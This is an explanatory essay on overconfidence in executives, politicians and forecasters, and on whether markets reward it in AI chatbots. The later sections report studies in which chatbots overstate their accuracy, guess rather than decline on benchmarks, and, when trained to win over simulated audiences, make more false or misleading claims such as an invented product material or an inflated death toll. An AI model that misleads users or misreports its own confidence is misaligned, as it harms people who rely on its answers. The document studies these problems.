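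Overconfidence in chief executives is also hard to measure. Economists often use a measure called Longholder, which classes chief executives as overconfident if they keep valuable stock options (rights to buy their company's shares at a fixed price) until shortly before the options expire. Someone whose wealth already depends heavily on one company would usually be wise to cash in earlier. But holding on shows optimism about the share price, not necessarily certainty, and may be due to inside knowledge or limits on selling. Because of these doubts, Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, used detailed personality assessments of chief executives to investigate what the measure captures.

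Banerjee, Dai and colleagues point out that boards lack full information even about internal candidates, because a chief executive's job differs from their previous jobs. Still, boards have known many of the candidates for years, which should help them tell skill from luck. A board would also learn more from how a manager made decisions than from the results. In the example with ten managers, the board could see that the winner had risked earning nothing only if it looked at the project as well as the profit.

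### Confident politicians

Voters have much less information about candidates than boards do, and many politicians believe that sounding sure wins votes. Moore and Bazerman (2022), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, describe research by Harold Zullow and Martin Seligman, who analysed the speeches of American presidential candidates and found that the more optimistic candidate had won nine elections out of ten. If optimism made no difference and each candidate had an even chance, the more optimistic one would win at least nine of ten elections only about 1% of the time.

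But optimism may not have caused the victories. A president seeking re-election in a strong economy has good reason to be optimistic and is also likely to win. Moore and Bazerman make this point themselves, and it also applies to confident athletes, whose ability may explain both their confidence and their wins.

Moore and Bazerman worry about a "confidence arms race" between political candidates, like the one among Radzevick and Moore's advisers. Politicians seldom say anything precise, so they can exaggerate with less risk than those advisers. In their example, Joe Biden took less of a risk by promising to "build back better" than he would have by promising a particular rate of economic growth.

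Some of the exaggeration is deliberate. In early 2020 Donald Trump repeatedly told Americans that COVID-19 would disappear, while privately admitting to the journalist Bob Woodward that he was playing it down to avoid a panic. Moore and Bazerman contrast him with the leaders of Taiwan and New Zealand, who gave stark early warnings and contained the virus. Their success shows that a leader can be candid about a threat and still govern effectively, but we can't infer from two selected examples how voters usually respond to candour.

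Voters may also find it hard to tell how confident a politician is. Moore and Bazerman cite experiments in which how assertive people sounded was only weakly related to how confident they said they were, or to the probability they gave of being right. A voter who judges by tone may therefore misjudge how confident even an honest candidate is.

### Whether confidence improves results

Employers and voters might have good reason to choose confident people if confidence improved performance. Many people believe it does. In a 2008 study by Armor, Massey and Sackett, also described by Moore and Bazerman, the overwhelming majority of respondents favoured optimism, even excessive optimism, because they thought it would help bring about what people hoped for.

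Elizabeth Tenney, Jennifer Logg and Moore tested this by changing people's confidence without changing their ability. Participants took a maths test, and the researchers then told some of them that they had done very well and others that they had done badly, regardless of their real scores. Both groups did about equally well on an equivalent test afterwards. Further experiments found no effect of confidence on trivia scores, athletic performance, physical endurance or attention.

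Other participants bet money on which group would do better on a maths quiz. They knew the researchers had assigned people to the two groups at random, so confidence couldn't be a sign of ability. They still bet on the confident group and lost money.

The confidence heuristic can't explain these bets. The bettors must have thought that confidence would cause success. An employer who thinks the same way might hire an overconfident candidate even after checking their record, hoping that confidence will improve the candidate's performance.

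The experiments don't rule out every benefit of confidence. Moore and Bazerman accept that it probably helps when it makes people persist or impresses someone whose approval they need. The participants worked on their own tasks and had nobody to lead. A chief executive who seems sure of a plan might persuade staff to work harder or investors to provide money, which might help the plan succeed. That would be an advantage in a leader, but not in someone hired to give accurate forecasts.

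### What employers can learn by watching

Brokerages acted on analysts' accuracy mostly when the stakes were high. Hong and Kubik also looked at whether brokerages took companies away from analysts who had forecast them badly. Across all companies, being in the least accurate tenth of analysts made no clear difference. For companies covered by at least 20 other analysts, it raised the chance of losing the assignment by about 2.5 percentage points. Being in the most accurate tenth didn't noticeably help an analyst keep an assignment.

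Even a brokerage that checked every forecast would have learned little about its analysts' overconfidence, because an earnings forecast is a single number with no probability attached. The brokerage can see that an analyst was ten cents out, but not whether the analyst had been 95% sure of being within two cents or had thought an error of 20 cents quite possible. To find out, it would have to ask analysts for ranges or probabilities and compare them with actual earnings.

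## Forecasting services whose accuracy is scored

Weather services attach probabilities to their forecasts every day, and contestants in forecasting tournaments do so for months at a time. Both soon learn whether they were right. If overconfidence survives mainly because clients can't see who is accurate, these forecasters should be much better calibrated than pundits or fund managers.

### Official weather forecasts

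Psychologists often treat weather forecasters as the model of good calibration. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) compares its forecasters with American meteorologists from a 1977 study, whose next-day rain forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.13. How good that score is depends on how often it rains. Where it rains on one day in five, someone who says "20%" every day would score 0.16.

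In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) compared forecasters with a simple rule that always gives the average chance of rain. They used almost 13 million forecasts made by the US National Weather Service and two companies for 734 places between 2008 and 2010. The Brier scores of the Weather Service's next-day forecasts were 47% lower than the simple rule's in the cooler half of the year and 36% lower in the warmer half.

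Most of the official probabilities were still slightly off. In the warmer months, the average next-day forecast gave a 19% chance of rain, and it rained 22% of the time. Some of this error came from how the service presented its forecasts. It used steps of ten percentage points, and Bickel and colleagues suggest reading its "40%" as about 45%. It also rarely displayed chances below 20%, and the study counted a missing forecast as zero. An average error of three points is small compared with the 20-point error Tetlock's experts made when they were 90% confident.

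### Why a company might predict too much rain

The Weather Channel, an American television network and website, has to please its viewers. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 14 months of its forecasts for 42 places with hourly rainfall records. Its same-day forecasts were well calibrated when they gave a chance of rain between 40% and 90%, but its low forecasts greatly overstated the chance of rain. When it gave a 20% chance, its most common same-day forecast, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10% would have carried one on all of those days and needed it on about one in 18.

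The writer Nate Silver argued that the channel did this on purpose. In an article reproduced in *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012), he wrote that people don't mind sunshine when rain was forecast, but blame the forecaster if unexpected rain ruins their picnic. According to an Econlib extract from Silver's book, Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, told him that with an unbiased forecast "we'd probably be in trouble".

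Bickel and Kim, who had also consulted Rose, suggested a more mundane explanation. The channel's meteorologists changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then adjusted the numbers, including the probability, as little as possible to fit. The software counted anything below 30% as a dry forecast, so it may not have distinguished properly between 5% and 20%. Both explanations could be true, since a company has little reason to fix a fault that prevents complaints.

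There is clearer evidence that the channel deliberately altered a different forecast. Bickel and colleagues report that it avoided saying "50%" because it believed viewers would take this to mean that it didn't know. A 50% chance is more than twice the average chance of rain, so forecasting one is informative. The channel made its forecasts worse by avoiding that number to seem more knowledgeable.

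The inflated rain forecasts were underconfident about dry weather. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it was 80% sure that it would stay dry, but it stayed dry 94.5% of the time. If Silver is right, the channel did this because customers minded unexpected rain more than unexpected dry weather. So a market can distort forecasts in whichever direction brings fewer complaints, which isn't always towards greater certainty.

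Viewers could have caught the bias with some work. Anyone who recorded 50 of the channel's 20% forecasts and what happened on those days would have had a better than 80% chance of noticing that the forecasts were too high. Collecting that many would have taken about six months. The channel didn't keep an archive of old forecasts, so Bickel and Kim had to collect them from its website every day. Finding the best local forecaster is even harder. In *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (1997), Brooks, Witt and Eilts collected about a year of official and media forecasts for Oklahoma City but could not clearly tell which was best.

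The bias may have shrunk later. A table by Bickel and colleagues shows that in the southeastern states between 2008 and 2010, it rained about 17% of the time when the channel forecast a 20% chance of rain. That figure includes forecasts made up to nine days ahead, so it isn't directly comparable with the 5.5% for same-day forecasts.

The official forecasts were also more skilful than the channel's, partly because the channel forecast slightly further ahead in western states. The official service still did better in the Northeast, where both forecast the same hours equally far ahead. This is only weak evidence that freedom from commercial pressure made its forecasts better, because the two organisations also had different tools and staff.

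### A tournament with a leaderboard

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, began a tournament in which five research groups forecast world events. Moore and colleagues studied three years of forecasts from one group, the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to run. Its 2,860 volunteers made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions, such as whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date.

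The rules prevented vague forecasts. Each question had a clear deadline and a clear test of what counted as a yes. IARPA left out questions it thought too easy, those where it put the chance of the event below 10% or above 90%. Forecasters had to divide 100% among all the possible answers, and could change their forecasts as often as they liked. They received Brier scores as questions closed, and a leaderboard ranked them by user name. They also earned $150 or $250 a year for taking part, regardless of their accuracy, so the reward for being accurate was mostly prestige.

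The forecasters were very well calibrated. On average, they were 65.4% sure of the answer they thought most likely, and were right 63.3% of the time. The gap was about two percentage points, compared with an average of nine in a review of earlier studies and 12 among the experts in Tetlock's first project. The Good Judgment Project's "superforecasters", a group of its most accurate members, can't explain the result, because Moore and colleagues left their forecasts out of the analysis.

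The volunteers did worst when they were most certain. They said they were 100% sure in about 8% of forecasts, and only 84% of those came true. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time. The errors were most common soon after a question opened, when forecasters had the least information. Moore and colleagues compare these forecasters to baseball players who swing for a home run and risk striking out. A leaderboard might encourage such risks, because a contest that only the best scorer can win rewards exaggeration. But people who were sincerely overconfident would have made the same forecasts.

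In an experiment within the tournament, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and gave some an hour of training. The training taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several opinions and beware of overconfidence.

| Volunteers | Average confidence | Right answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
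| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| In teams, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| In teams, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

An hour of training roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone, and the benefit lasted all year. Working in teams mainly made people more accurate. Earlier research on groups would suggest a worse result, since discussion often makes people more confident without making them more accurate. Moore and colleagues think it helped that team members were strangers whose only shared purpose was accuracy, so they didn't have to get along or impress one another.

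But the experiment doesn't show that scoring made people calibrated, because the researchers scored everyone. Even untrained people working alone were only about four points overconfident. They were well calibrated from the beginning, and those with three years' experience were no better calibrated than those with one, which suggests they hadn't learned calibration from their scores. Moore and colleagues admit that their results give "frustratingly few clues" about the cause.

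People may have been careful from their first forecast because they knew they would be scored. Having to consider every possible answer probably helped too, since earlier studies had found that it improves calibration. Or the tournament may have attracted people who were already careful, since a pundit who enjoys making bold claims would have had little reason to join. More than a quarter of the volunteers had doctorates, and many spent several hours a week forecasting for little money.

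The volunteers also had no clients and, as Moore and colleagues point out, had less to gain from bold claims than experts who appear in the media or sell books. They rated their expertise on each question, but those who rated themselves highly were not noticeably more accurate or better calibrated, so a client wouldn't have learned much by asking them how expert they were.

The research groups did have a client, IARPA, which scored each group's combined forecasts on hundreds of questions. After two years, it stopped funding every group except the Good Judgment Project, which had been the most accurate. This is a rare example of a buyer that collected numerical track records from competing advisers and hired on the basis of them, and it took a government budget to do so.

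### Economists who remain overconfident

Since 1968, economists at banks and other firms have forecast the American economy every quarter for the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They give probabilities as well as single best guesses. An economist might put a 50% chance on growth of 1% to 2% and a 30% chance on 2% to 3%. The organisers publish the answers, so the survey has numerical claims and a public record, two of the features that should encourage calibration.

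The economists were still badly overconfident. *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, by Sandy Campbell and Don Moore, examined 16,559 of their forecasts, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). On average, the economists were 53% sure of the range they thought most likely, but were right only 23% of the time. That 30-point gap is as large as Adviser B's. Even when they claimed to be 100% sure, they were right only about two thirds of the time.

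The economists weren't consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. In a summary of the study, Gaskell notes that some guessed too high and others too low, so averaging their forecasts was more accurate than relying on one economist. Experienced economists were right more often, but they were also more confident, which offset the gain.

An economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York got a more mixed result from the same survey. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024) compares forecasters' errors between 1982 and 2022 with the errors their own probabilities implied. For forecasts made one to two years ahead, the typical error was about 1.4 to 2 times as large as implied (two to four times when squared). For forecasts made less than a year ahead, the forecasters were, if anything, underconfident. The long-range estimates are imprecise, and the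 overconfidence they show for inflation could be due to chance.

Underconfidence at short range is hard to reconcile with an overall success rate of 23%. The two studies cover different years, and one counts how often the economists picked the right range while the other measures how far off they were. Revisions to official statistics may also matter. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022) note in *Surveys of Professionals* that the survey doesn't tell economists whether to predict the first estimate of growth or a later one, and a small revision can move the answer into the next range. But revisions are unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points.

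### Why a public record wasn't enough

One possible reason is that the published data, as Clements and colleagues explain, identify each economist only by a number. A bank's clients therefore can't look up its economist's record, and a well-calibrated economist can't use their record to win business.

But anonymity should also remove the temptation to show off. Lamont, in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that forecasters in Business Week's survey, who could win public credit for being right, made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became better established. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated the test on the anonymous survey and found the opposite. So publishing economists' names might give them a reason to be calibrated or a reason to be bold, depending on whether clients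 looked at the whole record or only remembered the best calls.

If the anonymous economists had nobody to impress, they probably believed most of what they said. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, fitted learning models to the survey's data and found that the economists put far too much trust in their own private information. But the economists may also have submitted forecasts they had prepared for clients, in which case the market could have caused some of the overconfidence.

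Another explanation is that the economists learn too slowly. They make eight forecasts of each year's inflation, the first almost two years ahead, but all eight are checked against a single outcome. Someone who was 53% sure each time and right 23% of the time would need 20 to 25 separate outcomes to have a good chance of noticing their overconfidence. That would take more than 20 years for forecasts of next year's growth, whereas a weather forecaster gets that many outcomes in a month.

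Forecasters may not be rewarded for calibration. An economist's employer and clients can easily check how far off a growth forecast was, but checking the economist's probabilities takes years of data and some arithmetic. The same is true of stock analysts, who publish forecasts under their own names and see the results within about a year. Fordham University's *How Over-Confident Are Financial Analysts?* describes a study of more than 200,000 earnings forecasts by over 6,000 analysts, which found strong and persistent overconfidence. So putting names on forecasts and checking them against results doesn't seem to be enough to prevent overconfidence when the forecasts carry no probabilities.

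### How much of the difference comes from scoring

Tetlock's first project casts doubt on whether scoring explains the contrast between the tournament's volunteers and the survey's economists. His experts had no leaderboard or prompt feedback. They were 12 points overconfident on average, but Moore and colleagues report that their overconfidence differed greatly between short-term and long-term questions.

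| Forecasters | What they learned about their accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament volunteers | Regular Brier scores and a ranking | 2 points |
| Tetlock's experts, short-term questions outside their field | No prompt feedback | About 3 points |
| Tetlock's experts, long-term questions in their field | No prompt feedback | Over 20 points |
| Economists in the survey | Official statistics, often a year or more later | 30 points |

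When Tetlock's experts answered short-term questions outside their own field, they were almost as well calibrated as the volunteers, even though no one showed them a score. The tournament's questions were also mostly short-term, staying open for an average of 114 days, so much of the volunteers' advantage over other forecasters may have come from the questions they answered. The gaps in the table are only roughly comparable because the questions differed in difficulty and number of possible answers.

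The survey's economists also did best on forecasts less than a year ahead. This is better evidence that quick feedback improves calibration than a comparison between professions, because the same people answered the same kinds of question. But it isn't proof. By the last quarter of a year, most of that year's growth has already happened, so the forecast is easier to make as well as quicker to check. Harder forecasts needn't be worse calibrated, since forecasters can express less confidence in them, but people seem not to lower their confidence enough.

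The evidence for the other features varies in quality. Scoring requires numerical claims, but the economists show that these aren't enough. The evidence that training and teamwork help comes from a randomised experiment. Moore and colleagues also cite experiments in which feedback, practice and rewards for accuracy reduced overconfidence, though most of these lasted a few laboratory sessions at most. The only evidence that a public score keeps professionals calibrated for years comes from comparing fields that also differ in many other ways.

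Who gives the reward, and for what, also matters. The Weather Channel's viewers judged it on individual misses, such as unexpected rain that ruined a picnic. Officials can face the same problem. In January 2015, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, warned of a blizzard that could be the worst in the city's history. The city closed its public transport but got much less snow than forecast. Had he played down the storm and been wrong, the criticism would probably have been harsher. Moore and colleagues suggest that intelligence analysts avoid numbers partly because they fear this kind of blame, and that the best defence is a long record of calibrated forecasts. That defence works only if the people assigning blame consider the whole record.

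A prediction market rewards forecasters more directly for accuracy. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a chance of about 70%. Overconfident traders tend to lose their own money, as they do in economic models. When a news programme quotes such a price, viewers can compare it with a commentator's opinion, but they can't learn from it how often that commentator has been right. To expose overclaiming, the programme would have to ask the commentator for a probability, record it and report the score.

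## Whether the pattern carries over to AI systems

*Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) reports that in a survey of 4,000 American consumers, 51% said they had used AI for financial advice or information. Such advice often comes from chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. These run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what text comes next.

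The argument that markets reward overconfidence would apply to chatbots if users can't easily find out how accurate a chatbot is, if they take confident wording as a sign of accuracy, if developers compete for users, and if making a model sound sure costs a developer less than making it right more often. Developers clearly do compete, but the other three conditions seem to hold for some uses of AI and not for others.

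### What users can check

A model gains little by sounding sure about work that a computer can check, because a user who runs the check doesn't have to judge the work by how it sounds. A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from earlier ones, and code either passes its tests or fails them. But a proof checker doesn't check whether the theorem is the one the user wanted, and code can pass every test and then fail in a situation nobody tested.

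Open-ended advice is much harder to check, and readers may judge it by its style instead of its quality. Kapadia and colleagues wrote advice on eight financial decisions in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community, keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same. Style strongly affected how 285 American adults rated the advice, and they liked the planner's style best even when they weren't told who had supposedly written it. The styles differed in tone and in how they laid out the reasoning, so participants weren't necessarily responding to confidence. Still, the result suggests a model could win trust by writing like a planner. Kapadia and colleagues point out that a professional style can be copied without the expertise or accountability people associate with it.

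An AI model's accuracy is in one respect easier to measure than a human expert's. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, note that a human expert's advice may depend on private information or personal judgement, while anyone can often reproduce a widely available AI system's advice by asking it the same question. One model also answers many people, so measuring its error rate is useful to all of them.

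Testers can also ask a model far more questions than a human adviser would agree to answer. For *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked each of 36 models 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Six thousand is more than four times the number of answers a client would need to tell Adviser A from the slightly less accurate Adviser B by counting mistakes.

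These records go out of date quickly. In about a year, at least four models from three companies have held the top score on this test. Developers also offer the same model with different settings for how much work it does on each question, and testers have to score each setting separately. An overall score may not apply to a particular user's question. When Jackson and colleagues published their results, models from three companies split the lead across the six broad fields they tested.

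Private conversations are even harder for outsiders to score. A user sees only their own chats, while a developer can often study those of millions of people. Developers are therefore in much the same position as the brokerages that knew how accurate their stock analysts were, and users are closer to the brokerages' clients. Users can look up test results, but Sah and colleagues' experiment with paid feedback suggests that people who already have a confident adviser may not bother.

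### Whether confident wording persuades users

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 Americans to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each person saw 40 answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or Google's PaLM 2 to multiple-choice or trivia questions. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they generally overestimated how accurate the answers were.

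People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. If you picked one right and one wrong answer at random, they would have been more confident in the right one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probability a model assigns to each possible answer, which users don't normally see, was a better guide. It was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

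The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", varying the wording independently of how likely the answer was to be right. People trusted answers more when the wording was more confident, as the confidence heuristic would predict. They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Like the confident posture in Tenney and colleagues' experiments, a long explanation may impress people without making a claim about accuracy that could prove false.

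Wording that matched the model's internal probability helped people judge which answers to doubt, but it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, because most of them didn't know enough to correct the model. They agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Someone who can't get a second opinion may therefore gain little from learning that a chatbot is unsure. The researchers' university noted in its summary of the study that chatbots didn't provide this kind of wording automatically (UC Irvine, 2025).

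Other experiments had similar results. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes earlier research in which, when an answer included a phrase such as "I'm not sure", people were more likely to check it themselves and relied less on wrong suggestions.

People may also read too much confidence into plain statements from a chatbot. In Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist who studies how confident chatbots are, compares them with human experts. People have practised reading each other's confidence since birth, and a furrowed brow or a slow answer can reveal doubt. A chatbot gives fewer such signs, so its users have to rely more on its words.

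Some results don't fit the confidence heuristic. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a study in which people trusted AI more when it expressed medium uncertainty. That resembles Gaertig and Simmons's finding that people don't mind uncertain advice if it still gives them an answer. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people wrongly dismissed a confident AI's accusations, the opposite of overreliance. So people may resist a confident system when they dislike what it implies.

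Users' preferences can also differ from what helps them, so developers who rely on those preferences can choose the wrong design. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared several ways for an AI system to help people evaluate information. The "Oracle" style improved people's accuracy most but was only moderately popular, while the most popular style produced no reliable improvement.

### Convincing advice that changed nothing

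People can find an AI adviser convincing without changing their behaviour. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and the rest got no advice.

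Participants rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than advice from a person. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random participant advised by the AI would have given a higher rating than a random participant advised by a person about 74% of the time. But average donations were £25.80 after advice from the AI, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

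This isn't strong evidence that convincing advice has no influence. When advisers suggested an amount, the AI's averaged £37 and the humans' £36, so there was little reason for the two groups to donate differently. There was also no right amount to give.

Maier and colleagues didn't vary how confident the advisers sounded, so confidence may not explain the ratings. The AI wrote about eight times as much as the human advisers, gave more reasons and more often affirmed what participants were doing (in 87% of conversations, compared with 47%). The human advisers were other participants rather than experts, so the study doesn't show that people would find a chatbot more convincing than a doctor or a financial planner.

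### Whether chatbots are overconfident

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people in five studies and found mixed results. In one, ChatGPT estimated that it would correctly predict the winners of 67.1% of American football games and got 66.4% right, which is very good calibration. Google's Bard estimated 66% and got 57%. For nine Academy Awards, Bard's successor, Gemini, estimated that it would get an average of 6.1 right, which matched its actual average.

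Gemini correctly identified about one of 20 hand-drawn sketches, after predicting it would get ten right. When it had finished, it estimated that it had gotten about 14 right.

The last two studies used questions with two possible answers. One set covered subjects such as sport and video games, and the other was about life at an unnamed American university, so that nobody could look up the answers. After answering all the questions, people and chatbots estimated how many they had got right. The table shows their average scores and these estimates.

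| | General trivia: right answers out of 22 | Estimated | University questions: right answers out of 30 | Estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5 | 9.7 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| ChatGPT | 13.8 | 17.2 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| Gemini Flash | 9.8 | 16.5 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 16.2 | 15.1 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| Claude Haiku | 13.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

Most of the chatbots overestimated their scores, some by a lot. But Claude Sonnet underestimated its score on the first test, and its estimate on the second was within about one question of its actual score. Bittel's headline that chatbots "remain overconfident" therefore overstates the results. ChatGPT and Claude were competing for users at the time, so the differences between products are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the market pushes every developer equally hard towards overconfidence.

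These figures measure how much models overestimate their total scores, which users seldom ask about, rather than how sure an ordinary answer sounds. They also come from models released between 2023 and early 2025, which newer ones have replaced.

Even a chatbot that estimates its total score well may fail to identify which of its answers are wrong. On the two trivia tests, the chatbots' stated confidence predicted whether an individual answer was right only modestly well at best, and sometimes no better than chance. A chatbot that hedged its answers based on such estimates would often hedge correct ones.

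In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI system's wrong answers. When the researchers added uncertain wording to only the wrong answers, people accepted 34% of them and still accepted most of the right ones. The researchers could target the wording this way only because they knew which answers were wrong. When they used the system's own uncertainty to decide where to add it, the wording appeared on 29 wrong answers and 13 right ones, and its effect on what people accepted was too small to distinguish from chance.

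### How training can favour confidence

Developers usually finish training a chatbot by collecting judgements of its answers and adjusting the model to produce answers that people prefer. Users' tastes can therefore shape the product directly, even before a developer loses customers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* describes research that attributes models' confident wording partly to this stage, because the people judging the answers prefer those that sound more certain.

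Chatbots' overconfidence has other causes too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense, 2026) studied six publicly downloadable models and found that training a model to follow instructions makes its calibration worse. The chat format adds to the problem, because models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it reduced this overconfidence. People who judge answers aren't directly rewarding models for favoring their own answers, so at least some of chatbots' overconfidence may be a side effect of how they work.

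### Models trained to win over an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when developers train models purely to beat a rival. The researchers had two small models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, write sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

Each time, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, all played by another AI model using different biographies, commented on both and picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the first model to write more like the winner. In one variant of the experiment, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They had told the models to stay truthful throughout.

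The table shows results for the version that used comments. An untrained model competing against itself would win 50% of the time. Another AI model, GPT-4o, counted the false or misleading messages, and its judgements mostly matched human ones in a check of 100 examples.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False or misleading before training | False or misleading after training |
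|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, a model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

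However, the models probably didn't win mainly by making misleading claims. Llama's gain in sales is equivalent to winning about 60 more contests out of 1,024, but it wrote only about three more misleading pitches, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. Qwen's pitches also became more misleading but hardly sold any better.

The rise in falsehoods also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with details such as age, income and education, the trained models still won more often and their sales pitches became more misleading, but election falsehoods didn't increase on average.

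Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 56% of 925 comparisons. But they only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy. They didn't spend money, receive the product or find out that a claim was false. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so the experiment assumed that buyers can't check a seller's claims. A real customer who receives a plastic case instead of a silicone one can return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may punish made-up claims.

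The experiment also measured deception rather than overconfidence. A pitch that invents a silicone case is confidently wrong, but El and Zou didn't ask the models how sure they were or have the audience choose between a confident claim and a cautious one. They show that training a model to please people who can't check its claims can make it less truthful, but not that such people prefer overconfident models to calibrated ones.

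### What users think of a chatbot that won't answer

Declining to answer is the most cautious thing a chatbot can do, and users dislike it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans 18 questions with answers from an AI system, some correct and some deliberately false. For most participants, the system refused to answer two or four of the questions.

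People were most satisfied with right answers, then with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals. They rated the false answers as less accurate than the right ones, so the false answers hadn't completely fooled them.

The results imply that correct answers scored roughly 3.8 out of 5 for satisfaction and false ones about 3.0. A bare refusal scored 1.2. When refusals were rare, adding a short reason, such as having found conflicting information, raised the score to 1.9. A developer who cared only about these ratings would never let the system refuse, because even an answer certain to be false would score higher.

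Refusing some questions also didn't lead participants to rate the system's other answers as more accurate than those of a system that never refused. Refusals might have had that effect, because a system that sometimes refuses could seem to answer only when it has good grounds.

Real users may be more forgiving of refusals than the participants, who hadn't asked the questions themselves and lost nothing if they believed a false answer. For example, a patient who had once taken a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice would probably value a refusal more.

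A refusal such as "I am unable to answer that question" also differs from an uncertain answer such as "probably B, but I'm only 60% sure", which gives the user an answer and a reason to check it. The experiments on human advisers suggest that people accept uncertain answers much more readily than refusals. Nahar and colleagues didn't test uncertain answers, so their results don't show that a developer has to choose between pleasing users and being honest about uncertainty.

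### Tests that penalise wrong answers

Many tests of AI models also encourage guessing, because they count only right answers. A guess with a 10% chance of being right can raise a model's score, and a wrong guess scores the same as no answer. Jackson and colleagues cite research arguing that such tests help explain why models keep producing plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations.

Their own test, AA-Omniscience, gives a model one point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives none for declining. The final score is the total as a percentage of the number of questions. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average. This is positive only if *p* is above 50%, so a model does best by declining whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. The instructions tell the models that declining is better than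 giving a wrong answer.

When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get for declining every question. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, and got 36% of the questions right. GPT-5 got 39% right but scored about −10 because it got almost half of the questions wrong.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, later reported a best score of 33, and then 44. In October 2026 it introduced a new version without the questions that had become too easy, and the best score on that version is 54.

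Much of the improvement came from models knowing more, and some still guess a great deal. On the original questions, Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% right and about 24% wrong, both better than Claude 4.1 Opus. But when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer rather than declining almost three quarters of the time, compared with about half for the older model. The questions it missed were probably harder, so this doesn't prove that it had become more reckless, but it does show that a developer can greatly improve a model's accuracy without making it any better at declining when it doesn't know.

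In the current results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, two models handle uncertainty very differently. The shares in the table are calculated from their published scores and rounded.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Partly right or declined | 37% | 10% |
| Score | 54 | 46 |

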